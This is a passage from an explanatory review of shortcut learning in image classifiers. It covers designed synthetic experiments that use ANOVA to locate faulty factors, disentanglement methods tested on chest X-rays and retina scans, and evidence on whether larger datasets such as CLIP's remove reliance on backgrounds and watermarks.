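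The program identified the background on Waterbirds, both shortcuts on UrbanCars, and sex on CelebA. The repair was still much weaker than with exact edits, because only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy after the repair was 42.8%, slightly below the unrepaired network's 44.8%. Alavi concludes that the editor, not the search for causes, limits the repair.

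Bad edits can also undo a repair. In the version of Waterbirds with watermarks, Alavi let 5% of the edits swap in the wrong kind of bird without changing the label. When training used only background edits, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

### Varying one factor at a time

Engineers control every factor in a computer-generated scene, including the lighting and the camera, so they can vary each one and see which ones affect the network's errors. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) describes such a method. It borrows from the statistical design of experiments, which plans a small set of trials so that researchers can separate the effects of several factors.

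The engineer generates pictures with planned combinations of factors, runs the network on them and records its loss on each. For every factor, an analysis of variance then calculates

F = (variance between the factor's levels) / (variance within them)

Suppose the loss is 1, 2 and 3 on three pictures with a plain background and 5, 6 and 7 on three with a complex one. The group averages are 2 and 6, and the overall average is 4. The variance between groups is 3 × (2 − 4)² + 3 × (6 − 4)² = 24 and the variance within them is 1, so F, the ratio of the two, is 24. If grouping the same six losses by lighting gives 1, 3, 6 and 2, 5, 7, F is only 0.4, and the background would then be the likely cause.

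Testing every combination of five two-level factors takes 32 pictures, but the paper gives a plan that needs only eight. In that plan, the settings of the first three factors determine those of the other two, so engineers cannot tell some effects of single factors from the joint effects of several. Sarkar's experiments did not test this plan, since they used 400 to 5,000 pictures covering the factors evenly.

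The method then looks for two kinds of fault. A coverage gap is a setting that was missing from the training data, such as objects that partly hide one another, and the remedy is varied new pictures. A shortcut is a factor that should not matter but affects the loss. The remedy for that is pairs of pictures that differ only in this factor, with a penalty on any difference between their embeddings:

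total loss = ordinary loss + 0.5 × (average squared difference between paired embeddings)

In the main experiment, a network labeled every pixel of simple scenes with three objects. Its 500 training scenes all had the same lighting, a plain background, an eye-level camera and no overlapping objects. Only the objects' material varied. Sarkar measured F on balanced scenes, then retrained the network with 100 new scenes and 200 pairs.

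| Factor | F before | F after |
|---|---|---|
| Background complexity | 89.8 | 9.8 |
| Brightness of the light | 10.3 | 97.6 |
| Objects hiding one another | 5.9 | 2.6 |
| Direction of the light | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| Camera angle | 2.2 | 134.5 |
| Material | 1.5 | 0.1 |

The analysis correctly identified the background as the main fault, and the correction mostly removed it. But F for the camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5, and F for brightness rose almost tenfold. Sarkar calls this sensitivity transfer. The paper suggests that a network has a limited capacity to represent features, so when the penalty suppresses its response to the background, the network uses the freed capacity for other irrelevant cues. The paper presents this as plausible but does not test it.

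The formula may also account for part of the jump. F divides the variance between camera angles by the variance within each angle, and before the correction the background caused much of the variance within each angle. Suppose the variance between angles is 10 and the variance within them is 5, so that F is 2. If removing the background's effect cuts the variance within angles to 0.1, F rises to 100 although the camera angle matters as much as before. The network also made far fewer errors overall, with its score for overlap with the correct areas, which runs from 0 to 1, rising from 0.948 to 0.998. An F of 134.5 therefore means that the camera angle explains much of the little loss that remained.

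The penalty did not help. Retraining on the chosen pictures without it gave a score of 0.9995, and retraining on 100 random scenes gave 1.000. In another experiment, a network that recognised shapes had learned to rely on their horizontal position and had seen them at few orientations. The correction raised its accuracy from 49.9% to 75.1% with the penalty and 79.0% without it, while retraining on random varied pictures raised it to 82.4%. The random pictures came from the same balanced pool as the test, which a real engineer would not have. Still, where a generator can easily vary everything, diagnosing the fault did little to improve the repair.

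The method can examine only the factors that the generator controls, and these scenes were far simpler than photographs. The generator must also change one factor at a time. When Sarkar tested a generator whose "style" setting also changed the size of objects, F for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1.

### Separating disease from shortcut

Another approach, called disentanglement, tries to store the disease and the shortcut in different parts of the embedding. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several versions. In most of them, the embedding has two halves. A classifier predicts the disease from z₁, another predicts the shortcut from z₂, and training minimises

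classification loss + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

where D measures how strongly the halves depend on each other and λ sets how much that counts.

For chest X-rays, the disease was fluid around the lungs and the shortcut was the patient's sex. The researchers chose the training images so that 95% showed either men with fluid or women without it. They then tested the networks on a set with the reverse pattern, where relying on sex gives mostly wrong answers. They did the same with scans of the retina, where the shortcut was a filter they had applied to the images. The table gives the AUROCs.

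| Method | X-rays, standard test | X-rays, reversed | Retina scans, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Disentanglement (distance correlation) | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Rebalancing and distance correlation | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Disentanglement (mutual information) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Rebalancing means showing the rare combinations more often. Distance correlation and mutual information are two ways to calculate D. On the X-rays, rebalancing alone produced nearly all of the gain, and the difference between 0.84 and 0.85 is well within the variation between training runs. Disentanglement added more on the retina scans.

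The embeddings differed more than the scores. After ordinary training on the X-rays, a simple classifier could identify a patient's sex from the disease half of the embedding 85% of the time. This fell to 67% with rebalancing and to 54%, close to guessing, with rebalancing and distance correlation. A network that still stores the shortcut might return to it after further training, though the study did not test this. The mutual-information version needed no rebalancing but took 52 minutes to train on the X-rays, compared with three minutes for rebalancing with distance correlation.

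All of these methods need a label for the shortcut, and each benchmark dataset contains only one planted shortcut. Müller and Berens warn that a model may switch to another shortcut once engineers remove the one they know about.

### Does more data make repairs unnecessary?

A developer might skip these repairs and train on a larger and more varied collection instead. CLIP's robustness is the best argument for this, and Li and colleagues' watermark test supports it. The watermark lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 26.7 points but CLIP's by only 4.4. It raised ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" by 7.6 points and CLIP's by 0.01.

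The watermark still raised CLIP's accuracy on real cartons by 12 points, however. Li and colleagues also found watermarked cartons in LAION, so a larger collection from the web can contain the same misleading pattern. Training on more images did not reliably reduce reliance on backgrounds either. One network trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, with a last layer fitted to ImageNet, lost 10.4 points of accuracy when researchers replaced the backgrounds with random ones. A network of the same design trained on ImageNet alone lost 5.4.

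Models that answer questions about pictures also have this problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of them on 124 misleading patterns and found that even the best models often relied on these patterns. Further training on artificial examples helped with patterns the models had not seen before, but lowered their overall performance. Models have improved a great deal since, so these results may overstate how often current ones fail. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that current remedies leave the learned associations between objects and backgrounds in place, but it gives this as a reason for its method, not as a measured result.

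For medical images, Müller and Berens doubt that larger datasets alone will help, because merging data from many hospitals can create a strong link between an image's source and its diagnosis. Zech and colleagues' experiment with equal pneumonia rates suggests a simple check. Developers who combine data from several hospitals can compare disease rates at each one before training and rebalance the data if they differ.
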